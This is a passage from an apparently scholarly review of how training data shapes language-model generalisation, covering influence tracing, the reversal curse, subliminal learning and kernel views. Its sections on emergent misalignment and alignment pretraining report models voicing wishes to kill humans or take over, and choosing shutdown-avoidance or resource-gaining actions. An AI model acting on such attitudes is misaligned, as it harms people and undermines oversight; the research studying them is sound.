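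Chang and colleagues also trained models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters on the same passages in the same order. As the models grew and training went on, TrackStar became better at finding sentences that state a given fact. The researchers conclude that more capable models depend more on texts containing the facts they recall. The result for the largest model may be an underestimate, because compressing its gradients less was still improving its scores.

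For simple facts, then, larger models seem to be influenced more by the texts that BM25 finds most easily, since a sentence stating a fact usually contains the same names as the question. Agreement between gradient scores and word overlap might rise with model size for such questions and fall for others, so the average over both could stay flat. This fits the Anthropic survey, in which the largest model's influential texts for the inflation query linked inflation to the Consumer Price Index far more often than the smallest model's did. In both cases, the larger model's influential texts are more relevant to the question without sharing fewer words with it.

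Influential texts can look procedural even when the model can't carry out the procedure. The 8-billion-parameter model solved only 1.6% of a set of arithmetic word problems, yet when Chang and colleagues traced the correct answers, the top passages were generally calculations and similar word problems. Ruis and colleagues have a stronger case because they traced solutions to questions that their models could usually answer.

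### Exact matches in the full training data

Searching for identical strings is fast enough to cover a whole training corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the system searches 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a string can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and rarest matching strings, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25. Tracing an answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

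The search for matching text covers all the training data, so it doesn't leave out decisive documents as a sample might. In one example, the model solves a competition problem, and its step calculating the 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears word for word in the fine-tuning data. But a model that had learned the formula could write the same line without having seen it, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer.

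Exact matching is better for measuring how much of an answer repeats training text, and where. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and 1% in the decision. The decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning, so these shares do not show that a smaller proportion of the decision's tokens was copied.

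Small changes in wording can seriously weaken this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, because these rarely contain a renamed variable. On fragments of more than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points (out of 100) below that of a competing method, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that occur in many programs. The binary search code with single-letter names that Grosse and colleagues traced would be hard to match for the same reason, whichever model wrote it.

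### Finding the source of a reworded answer

External embeddings also have trouble when the question is disguised, though they should cope better with rewording. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things. They further trained nine models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these articles and reworded versions, then asked questions about the contents. Some questions were plain, and others were disguised by swapping content words for unrelated ones, adding a role-play scenario or irrelevant filler, or phrasing the question indirectly.

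The candidates also included near-copies of the articles that lacked the facts needed for the answer, to detect methods that match only on topic. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method put a correct source among its top ten documents for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Plain | Swapped words | Role-play | Filler | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash (word overlap) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
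| BGE text embeddings | 33.3 | 13.4 | 30.6 | 13.8 | 5.9 |
| Internal states combined with embeddings | 57.8 | 37.7 | 43.5 | 38.1 | 9.6 |
| Scorer trained on known sources | 76.7 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 18.2 |

The MinHash figures are weak evidence about word overlap in general, because MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity, which is always tiny between a short answer and a long article, even if the article contains every word of the answer. Li and colleagues did not test BM25, which search engines use for short queries like these.

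The trained scorer learned from answers paired with their sources. Across the disguised questions, it beat the best of the simpler text-comparison methods by 27 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 20 points for Qwen3-8B, and by less for smaller models. Li and colleagues suggest that more information about sources can be recovered from the internal states of larger models. That would fit the trend towards abstraction, but the gain also depends on how well the other methods do, which varies between models of the same size. For example, on plain questions, BGE embeddings of the answer alone found a source 31% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

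### Choosing a measure

Exact matching over the whole corpus is the natural way to find out whether a model has repeated a passage. BM25 takes little compute and is hard to outperform at finding a document that supports a factual answer, as long as the question and the document use the same names. If the wording has changed, embeddings or a trained scorer will do better. None of these methods shows that a document changed the model, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that a high rank is not a causal claim.

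Researchers who want to know which texts to add to or remove from the training data need gradient scores, preferably checked with some actual training. Schoenegger and Roth advise against substituting one family of scores for another to save compute. Their advice applies to the keyword filter that Grosse and colleagues sometimes used before computing influence.

A study of abstraction needs both gradient scores and text-based measures of similarity. Gradient scores can select the 100 most influential texts for each query in models of several sizes. BM25, which scores word overlap, and an external embedding model can then measure how similar those texts are to the query. Because neither text-based measure depends on the traced model, any change in similarity across model sizes must come from the selection of texts. If BM25 similarity fell as models grew while embedding similarity held steady,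 the influential texts would share fewer of the query's words but remain as close to its meaning. If both fell, the gradient scores might be noisy, or the texts might share a method with the query that neither measure detects. Someone would have to read the texts to find out which.

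## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can test influence by choosing or altering the training texts, training a model on them, and observing what it does in situations the texts do not cover, rather than estimating influence in a finished model. If a comparison model trained on control texts behaves differently, the difference in the texts is the likely cause, whether or not a reader can see how the texts relate to the behavior.

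Data-based prediction needs a similarity measure, a rule for deciding which training examples are closest to a new situation. By varying the wording, order or attitude of the training texts, researchers can find out which of these properties the measure has to include. Most of these experiments fine-tune a pretrained model on short examples, so researchers learn more from them about late training than about pretraining.

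### Rules and stored examples

Suppose a model learns to call red squares and red circles "dax" and blue circles "wug". It then has to name a blue square, which it has never seen. A model that follows the simplest rule will use only colour and answer "wug". A model that compares the blue square with stored examples will give either name about equally often, because the blue square has the same shape as the red square and the same colour as the blue circle.

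Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used this design to study transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. They trained small transformers from scratch on lists of numbers that stood for colours and shapes. The models followed the rule when the names stayed the same throughout training, which allowed the models to store them in their parameters. When the examples appeared only in the prompt, the models gave the two names equally often.

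They then gave pretrained language models prompts with colours, shapes and nonsense names. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, partly followed the rule. A 7-billion-parameter model followed it less, and a 1-billion-parameter model relied almost entirely on resemblance.

This tests the effect of scale directly, but only for examples in a prompt, which do not change the parameters. Chan and colleagues did not test how pretrained models generalise from their training data, because that would have required large-scale retraining. The result is therefore consistent with the trend that Grosse and colleagues reported, but does not test it. The small transformers are slight evidence against the trend, because they followed a rule learned in training despite their size.

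In this design, following the rule amounts to using a similarity measure that ignores shape, which makes the blue circle the closest example to the blue square. Knowing that shape doesn't matter is the hard part, because no single example shows it. It takes a comparison of the red square with the red circle, so the right measure depends on the training set as a whole.

### Acting on a description

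In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can act on a description of a behaviour when their training data contains no examples of it. They call this out-of-context reasoning, because the description is in the training data and not in the prompt. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked the model, in English, how Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather. A correct reply had to be in German, although the model had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies.

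Training on 300 copies of each description had almost no effect. The model scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots' tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it scored 17%.

In a harder version, one set of documents described each chatbot's task, another named the company that made it, and the prompt mentioned only the company. The documents describing the task therefore shared no keywords with the prompt. The best model scored only 9%, though with one prompt GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the questions meant for Pangolin.

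Berglund and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 and two of LLaMA. In both families, larger models were better at acting on the descriptions. Even the smallest models could learn to recall a description when asked about it in new words, so they mainly lacked the ability to act on it. Part of the gap reflects general ability, because smaller models also did worse when the prompt contained the description.

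Any measure that scores each training text separately and adds up the scores would give 300 copies of a sentence about as much weight as 300 paraphrases, yet only the paraphrases changed the model's behaviour. Influence functions have the same limitation because they estimate the effect of 300 copies as 300 times the effect of one.

A description can also have its main effect later in training. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the chatbot descriptions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write film reviews as Pangolin. Each review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for being in German, though the prompt did not mention German. Models not trained on the descriptions of Pangolin did not learn to write in German and earned about 0.95 points per review. Models trained on them wrote 88% of their reviews in German and earned about 9.2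 points per review. A search for training texts similar to a German film review would probably have missed these English descriptions.

A model can learn a fact that no single training text states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models could state a fact that was only implicit across many separate examples, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the study did not examine scale carefully. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning five models on new facts produced both correct and false inferences, because the models extended associations between concepts even when one did not follow from the other. A measure that counted only what the texts logically imply would miss the false inferences.

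### Facts learned in one direction

The influence scores that Grosse and colleagues computed depended strongly on word order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same dependence by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as a composer's name and the title of her work. They gave each fact in 30 paraphrases that all kept the same order, then asked about it in both orders. The table shows how often the 175-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

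| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The failure was the same in every GPT-3 size tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. More training data did not help, and neither did including other facts in both orders. Yet the models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

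The researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They treated this as tentative evidence because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

Later research suggests that the way models are trained contributes to the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, and that training on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, reduces it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%.

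Even with the remedies, a model may not store a fact as a single entry that it can use in either direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that reversal succeeds only if training explicitly requires the model to predict the item that normally comes first. Judging from their internal states, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

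A similarity measure therefore has to account for direction as well as meaning. A 500-fold increase in model size did not make the models' use of a fact any less dependent on the order in which it was stated.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that expressed a willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers. The effect is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful or contrary to what the developers intended. Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen after the fact, but only 6% were on 48 questions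 fixed in advance.

Insecure code and a question about ruling the world share few words and differ in subject and method. The assistant's attitude is a more plausible link, because the assistant in the training examples gives its user something harmful without a warning.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether the effect depends on model size. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 openly available models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment as the difference between a model's scores after training on secure code and on insecure code.

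Only two of the 12 open models showed a significant difference with both random seeds. The difference was about 1 point for Qwen3-235B (235 billion parameters). For DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion), it was 3 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and emergent misalignment was 0.67, and it was 0.90 with harmful medical advice instead of code.

This comparison tests scale, and the result fits the idea that larger models generalise from less obvious similarities. However, the models also differ in family and training, and the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a significant effect with only one of the two seeds, although it is just as large. Smaller models can become misaligned too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters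 on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The size at which the effect appears evidently depends on the training data and the test.

Broad misalignment also depends on how long training lasts. After 8 of 40 training steps with one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code but showed no significant misalignment elsewhere. Broad misalignment appeared only with further training on the same kind of examples. A similarity measure based only on the texts could not predict that change.

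#### A shared character

One explanation is that the fine-tuning examples strengthen a character that the model had already learned to imitate in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, identified a "toxic persona" feature, which is a pattern in the model's internal activity. Narrow training on incorrect answers in many fields activated such features. Strengthening them made a model more misaligned, and suppressing them made it less so.

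Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening one feature in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, without any harmful fine-tuning, made 62% of its answers misaligned. Strengthening randomly chosen features in the other three models almost never had this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a related experiment by Su and colleagues, in which training examples written in character spread misalignment more widely than examples that were merely wrong.

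To find out what these features correspond to in pretraining, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included many stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning did change the models' behaviour after a language model rewrote the same content as instructions and responses.

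A shared attitude is therefore not enough, and the training text may also have to resemble an assistant answering a user or use phrasing typical of language models. The experiment does not separate these two possibilities. It also ranked documents by how strongly they activated a feature, which does not show that those documents taught the model the feature.

#### Closeness to the training prompts

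Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil character is misleading and that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar examples. To measure similarity, they recorded the activity in a middle layer of the model for each of 822 test prompts before fine-tuning, and calculated its distance from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to this average drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful fine-tuning.

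The prediction would probably be less accurate for a single prompt than the correlation suggests, because the researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. For three of the four datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts give a model more room to say something harmful. Still, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

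Format also affected the results. When Li and colleagues turned bad medical advice into code, or insecure code into advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment was on average 52.5% lower in the code format. Response length can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths.

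Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models became less harmful as the distance increased, while models prompted to act evil did not. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with an evil character in every situation. It doesn't rule out an evil character that some prompts bring out more than others.

The two explanations may account for different parts of the misbehaviour. In the medical data, the prompts are ordinary requests, such as whether a new exercise routine affects eligibility to donate blood, and only the answers are harmful. Closeness to the training prompts could determine where the model misbehaves, while the attitude of the answers determines how. A useful similarity measure would then have to compare prompts with prompts and also account for the character of the responses.

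The distance depends on the model's own internal activity, so which prompts are close can differ between models. If insecure code is closer to ordinary questions in larger models, that could explain the correlation with size. Li and colleagues used models with between 14 and 32 billion parameters, too narrow a range to test this.

### Traits carried by numbers

Subliminal learning is a harder case for any measure based on reading the texts. Cloud and colleagues introduced the basic experiment in 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on them without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

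*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposed explanation, that a model cannot raise the probability of certain tokens without also raising that of some unrelated ones. For example, the instruction about cats might make the teacher slightly more likely to write 087. A student with nearly the same parameters may imitate this most easily by making the same internal change, which would also make it more likely to say "cat". According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect depends on a small number of tokens at which teachers with different traits would make different predictions, and mostly disappears if the student does not learn from them.

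The account suggests that teacher and student must share an origin, and early experiments seemed to confirm this. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the requirement in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by varying the parameters' starting values, the order of the pretraining data, and the models' size and design. They trained many students with different settings and counted those that named the teacher's animal with higher probability than every control student. The table gives the median gain for only these students, so it overstates the typical gain across all students.

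| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model (160 million parameters) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting values and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million) | 18% | 1.9 |
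| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared origin makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models when the teacher's outputs answer a broad range of questions, although such text can carry much more meaning than a list of numbers.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters, and that it disappeared when they trained every parameter. Tang and colleagues, however, observed the effect when training all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so it does not require LoRA. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named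 wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but in only 13% without it.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the signal lies in how often each number appears. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the frequencies the teacher had used, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A statistician could therefore detect part of the signal by counting the numbers, but the counts would not show that it concerns an animal.

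The effect on the student, by contrast, does depend on meaning. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers that preferred one colour made their students more likely to choose similar colours as well.

Lists of numbers can make a model prefer cats even though they have no lexical, thematic or procedural similarity to the outputs they influence. They do not fit on a scale from shared wording to shared ideas, so growing abstraction cannot completely explain what makes training texts influential. The relevant similarity is between the changes that two texts make to a particular model's parameters. Gradient scores could in principle detect this similarity, but because 10,000 lists contribute, each would probably receive a small score and rank below more obviously related texts.

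Subliminal learning also makes it harder to dismiss influential texts that look irrelevant, such as the eclipse timetable that ranked first for one of Ruis and colleagues' slope questions.

None of these experiments shows whether subliminal learning grows with scale. Tang and colleagues varied size only to create a mismatch between teacher and student, and their models were small. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but for only four animals in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nief and colleagues changed the LoRA settings and found the effect for more animals in the same Qwen model, so the difference between the GPT and Qwen results may have had little to do with size.

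### Adding texts about AI to pretraining

Grosse and colleagues found science fiction about a computer among the texts that most influenced an assistant's refusal to be shut down. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether texts about AI shape how a model acts as an AI assistant. It compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AI systems made misaligned choices for one version and aligned choices for the other.

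The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, the held-out scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

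| Pretraining data | Scenarios with related documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents affected the held-out scenarios about as much as the scenarios they covered, so their influence did not depend on matching the scenario. The misaligned documents had a small effect on the scenarios they covered and none on the held-out ones. This may be because ordinary web text already contains so much about dangerous AI that adding more makes little difference, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

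These documents, which include news reports, research papers and fiction, describe what AI systems do, but the test is about what the model itself would do. As in the Pangolin experiment, the model has to apply a description to its own behaviour, and the similarity that matters seems to include who is acting as well as what happens. But none of the four main versions had documents in which people made good choices under pressure, so the model might have learned either something about AI assistants in particular or a general preference for the more responsible of two options.

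The documents also explain why the AI system rejected the alternative, and this explanation may be important. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites earlier findings that texts linking a behaviour to its underlying value improve how models generalise in later fine-tuning. It also cites findings that examples work better when they explain why a response is appropriate than when they only show the response. If such explanations matter here, two texts could be similar because they give the same reasons, even if the actions differ.

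The effects partly survived further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models to act as assistants and gave them a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model pretrained on ordinary web text then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added aligned documents. Contrary to what its pretraining data would suggest, the model with added misaligned documents was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The aligned documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful examples.

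The timing of the documents also matters. Adding a tenth as many aligned documents, all in the last 1% of base-model training, worked nearly as well as spreading the full number throughout. After assistant training without a system prompt, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2% with the smaller, late set and 13.2% with the full set. This fits the evidence that influence can fade during training, and it means a forecaster would have to consider where a text appears in training as well as its content.

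Tice and colleagues trained models of only one size and could not afford to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Their results show that training texts can change what a model does in situations that share their theme, but not that this influence grows with scale. They cite earlier evidence that tendencies from pretraining are harder to overwrite in larger models, and leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to influence a much larger model.

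## Whether similarity to training data can stand in for a procedure

The experiments on training data suggest that nobody can choose the right similarity measure just by reading the texts. A forecaster might instead derive the measure from the model. One could then argue that data-based prediction and procedure attribution will converge.

### The convergence argument

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

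1. As models grow, the training examples that influence their answers resemble the query less in wording and more in theme or method.
2. A data-based forecast is accurate only if the forecaster counts two questions as similar when the model treats them as similar.
3. If the trend goes far enough, the model will treat two questions as similar when the same procedure solves both.
4. Both kinds of forecaster will then predict the same answers.

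The evidence that influential examples become more abstract as models grow is stronger for some kinds of query than for others, and even a clear trend would not show where it ends. Influence might end up depending on a mixture of method, layout and wording, which would also fit the correlated influence across slope questions.

The premise about accurate forecasts matters only where similarity measures give different predictions. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, a forecaster who compares colour and shape and one who compares colour alone will both expect "dax" for a red square. Only the blue square shows which forecaster uses the same measure as the model. A forecaster with the wrong measure can therefore succeed for a long time and then fail on the first unfamiliar question.

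A very small example shows that the argument's step from a shared procedure to shared forecasts needs to be revised, though it looks like the safest part.

### Adding with one stored example

Suppose that a predictor has stored one training example, the pair (3,4) with the answer 7. It answers a new question by scaling the stored answer:

answer = 7 × (similarity of the new pair to (3,4)) ÷ (similarity of (3,4) to itself)

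Let similarity be the number of positions where two pairs match. Then (3,4) has a similarity of 2 to itself and 1 to (3,5), so the answer for (3,5) is 3.5. The pair (10,20) doesn't match the example in either position, so it gets 0.

Now let similarity be the product of the two pairs' sums. The similarity of (3,4) to itself is 7 × 7 = 49, to (3,5) is 7 × 8 = 56, and to (10,20) is 7 × 30 = 210. The answers for (3,5) and (10,20) are 8 and 30, both correct. The table adds a third measure, the dot product, which multiplies the pairs' first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together, and adds the results.

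| Similarity measure | Answer for (3,5) | Answer for (10,20) |
|---|---|---|
| Count of shared numbers | 3.5 | 0 |
| Dot product | 8.12 | 30.8 |
| Product of the two sums | 8 | 30 |

The last predictor uses only one stored example, yet it can add any two numbers because its similarity measure already includes addition. Calculating how similar (10,20) is to (3,4) on this measure requires adding 10 and 20. The example itself contributes very little. Replacing it with (1,1) and the answer 2 would leave every prediction the same, whereas replacing the other two predictors' examples would change some of their answers. Swapping the stored examples for other correct ones is a rough test of how much a prediction depends on the data.

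The dot product behaves differently when the predictor stores a second example, (4,3) with the answer 7. Giving each example a weight of 1/7 reproduces both stored answers. For (10,20), the dot products are 110 and 100, and a seventh of their total is 30. The predictor now adds every pair correctly. The addition comes from the two examples, since the same similarity measure would work equally well for subtraction. A model can therefore give exactly the answers a procedure would even though its similarity measure does not group questions by procedure.

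Grouping questions by procedure is also not enough to produce the right answers. If similarity is 1 when the same procedure solves both questions and 0 otherwise, every addition question is equally similar to (3,4), and the predictor always answers 7. Normalising the product of sums, by dividing it by each pair's sum, has the same effect for positive numbers, because every similarity becomes 1.

Attribution researchers sometimes normalise gradients in a similar way to find related texts, as in TrackStar. But a list of texts that share a method with the question shows only which method applies, and predicting 30 still requires applying that method to 10 and 20.

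### Similarity measures that come from training

Each measure in the table comes from a simple model trained by gradient descent, which moves the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. A model that computes *w*(*x* + *y*), with *w* as its only parameter, has the gradient *x* + *y*, so multiplying the gradients for two pairs gives the product of their sums. A model that computes *ux* + *vy* has the gradient (*x*,*y*), which gives the dot product. A model with a separate parameter for every number in each position gives the count of shared numbers. If the parameters start at zero and training on (3,4) continues until the error disappears, these models produce exactly the answers in the table.

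Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, generalised this connection to any model trained by gradient descent. A kernel machine stores training examples and answers a query with a weighted sum of the query's similarities to them, as measured by the kernel.

The derivation follows the answer to a query *x* during training. At each moment, every training example moves the parameters along its own gradient, and the size of the move depends on how strongly the loss responds to the model's output for that example. The effect on the answer to *x* is proportional to the dot product of the gradients for *x* and for the example. Adding up these effects over all examples and the whole training run gives

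final answer = answer before training + Σ *a*ᵢ*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

Here *K*, the path kernel, is the dot product of the example's and the query's gradients, accumulated along the path the parameters took. The weight *a*ᵢ is how strongly the loss responded to example *i*, on average, with moments counting more when the example and the query had similar gradients. Domingos concludes that deep networks in effect memorise their training data and match new questions against it, and he doubts the common view that they discover new representations of it.

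Like the path kernel, the influence function measures similarity by comparing gradients, and swapping the query's gradient with the training text's doesn't change the score. It uses only the finished model, while the path kernel covers the whole training run. Researchers who rank texts by influence are therefore already using a similarity measure computed from the trained model.

The weights are a weak point in the comparison with kernel machines. In an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed numbers, but Domingos notes that his depend on the query. If a forecaster could choose a new weight for each question, a single stored example could account for any behaviour. With the dot product, (10,20) has a similarity of 110 to (3,4), so a weight of 30/110 gives 30, the correct answer, and a weight of 21/110 gives 21. Domingos derives the weights from training rather than choosing them freely, but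 computing them requires following the query through the whole training run. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer an earlier line of the derivation, which shows that the network's change at each moment has exactly the form of a kernel machine.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, raise two further problems. Adding up the moments of training gives a collection of kernel machines rather than a single similarity measure to analyse, and real training takes steps too large for the smooth path that Domingos assumes. They derive an exact result for classifiers, which assign a log-probability to each possible label. The usual loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label, so a given change in that log-probability always changes the loss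 by the same amount, and the varying weights become constants. An answer's log-probability is then its starting value plus a sum of gradient products, one for each training example at each step, with the query's gradient averaged over the step.

The exact result requires the untrained model to give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting its last layer to zero. They computed the kernel for small networks, including ones that classify images. A similar formula should in principle hold for a language model, which is also a classifier because it assigns probabilities to a fixed list of tokens. But the calculation needs gradients from every step of training, so it is far more demanding than calculating an influence score.

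None of this shows that a trained network lacks a procedure. The model *w*(*x* + *y*) is a kernel machine, yet it adds perfectly after one example. Domingos argues that his result helps explain why networks often get worse as queries move away from the nearest training example. But this distance depends on the kernel. He points out that the peaks of a sine wave are close together in gradient space, however far apart they are on the axis. In a deep network, the gradients also change as the parameters change, so training partly determines the measure of distance and might make it suitable for addition. Domingos would describe this as selecting features that the network's design already made available, but the forecast is the same whether training selected the measure or invented it.

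### Networks that found the algorithm and networks that did not

Courtois and colleagues gave networks rows of pixels with marks at the edges of shapes and tested whether they could fill in the interiors. A simple algorithm solves this problem by going from left to right, counting the marks and filling a pixel whenever the count is odd.

In the smallest version, each row had 64 pixels and two marks, and the network only had to decide whether the central pixel was inside the shape. After training on 1,024 examples, it answered correctly on all 2,016 possible inputs. A forecaster who assumed the network was using the right algorithm would therefore have predicted every answer correctly on this problem.

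Yet by the network's own similarity measure, based on normalised gradients, the inputs most similar to a given row were those that shared exactly one of its two marks. This is closer to lexical than to procedural similarity, because moving the other mark can change the answer. The network's behaviour matched the procedure completely, but the measure did not reveal that procedure, just as the dot product did not in the addition case. The top-ranked texts for a language model could mislead researchers in the same way.

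For longer rows, Courtois and colleagues designed a network that could carry out the counting algorithm if it had the right parameters. When the network was wide enough, it learned the algorithm from rows with 10 marks, and its error was only about one in ten million on rows with 20 marks. Small changes in design had large effects. After they enlarged one of the network's filters, it no longer found the solution. After they added extra layers, it found an approximate solution that worked less well as the number of marks increased:

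| Marks in the row | Error with the original design | Error with extra layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | not reported | about 0.0001 |
| 10 (as in training) | not reported | about 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.0000001 | about 0.01 |

They also trained a standard image network to fill in outlines of two-dimensional shapes, using 10,000 examples. Its filled shapes overlapped the correct ones by 99.8% on test images of the usual kind, but by only 51% on one much more convoluted shape.

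Courtois and colleagues read these results as support for Domingos, since a network that learns from similarity has no guarantee of working far from its training data. That guarantee is indeed missing, but a kernel-machine description applies to successful and unsuccessful networks alike, so it cannot explain the difference between them. In a related test with more than two marks, networks trained with plain gradient descent lost accuracy outside the training set, and switching to another training algorithm, Adam, fixed the problem. Courtois and colleagues could not derive their version of the theorem for Adam, whose relative AdamW is common in language-model training. These networks were tiny and worked on pixels, so the experiments show what is possible in principle, but not which outcome is more likely in a large language model.

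### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that similarity could explain anything by itself. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argues that any two things are alike in some way. If every possible grouping counts as a property, any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. People avoid this problem by caring about some properties more than others. At an airport, a pilot compares bags by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination.

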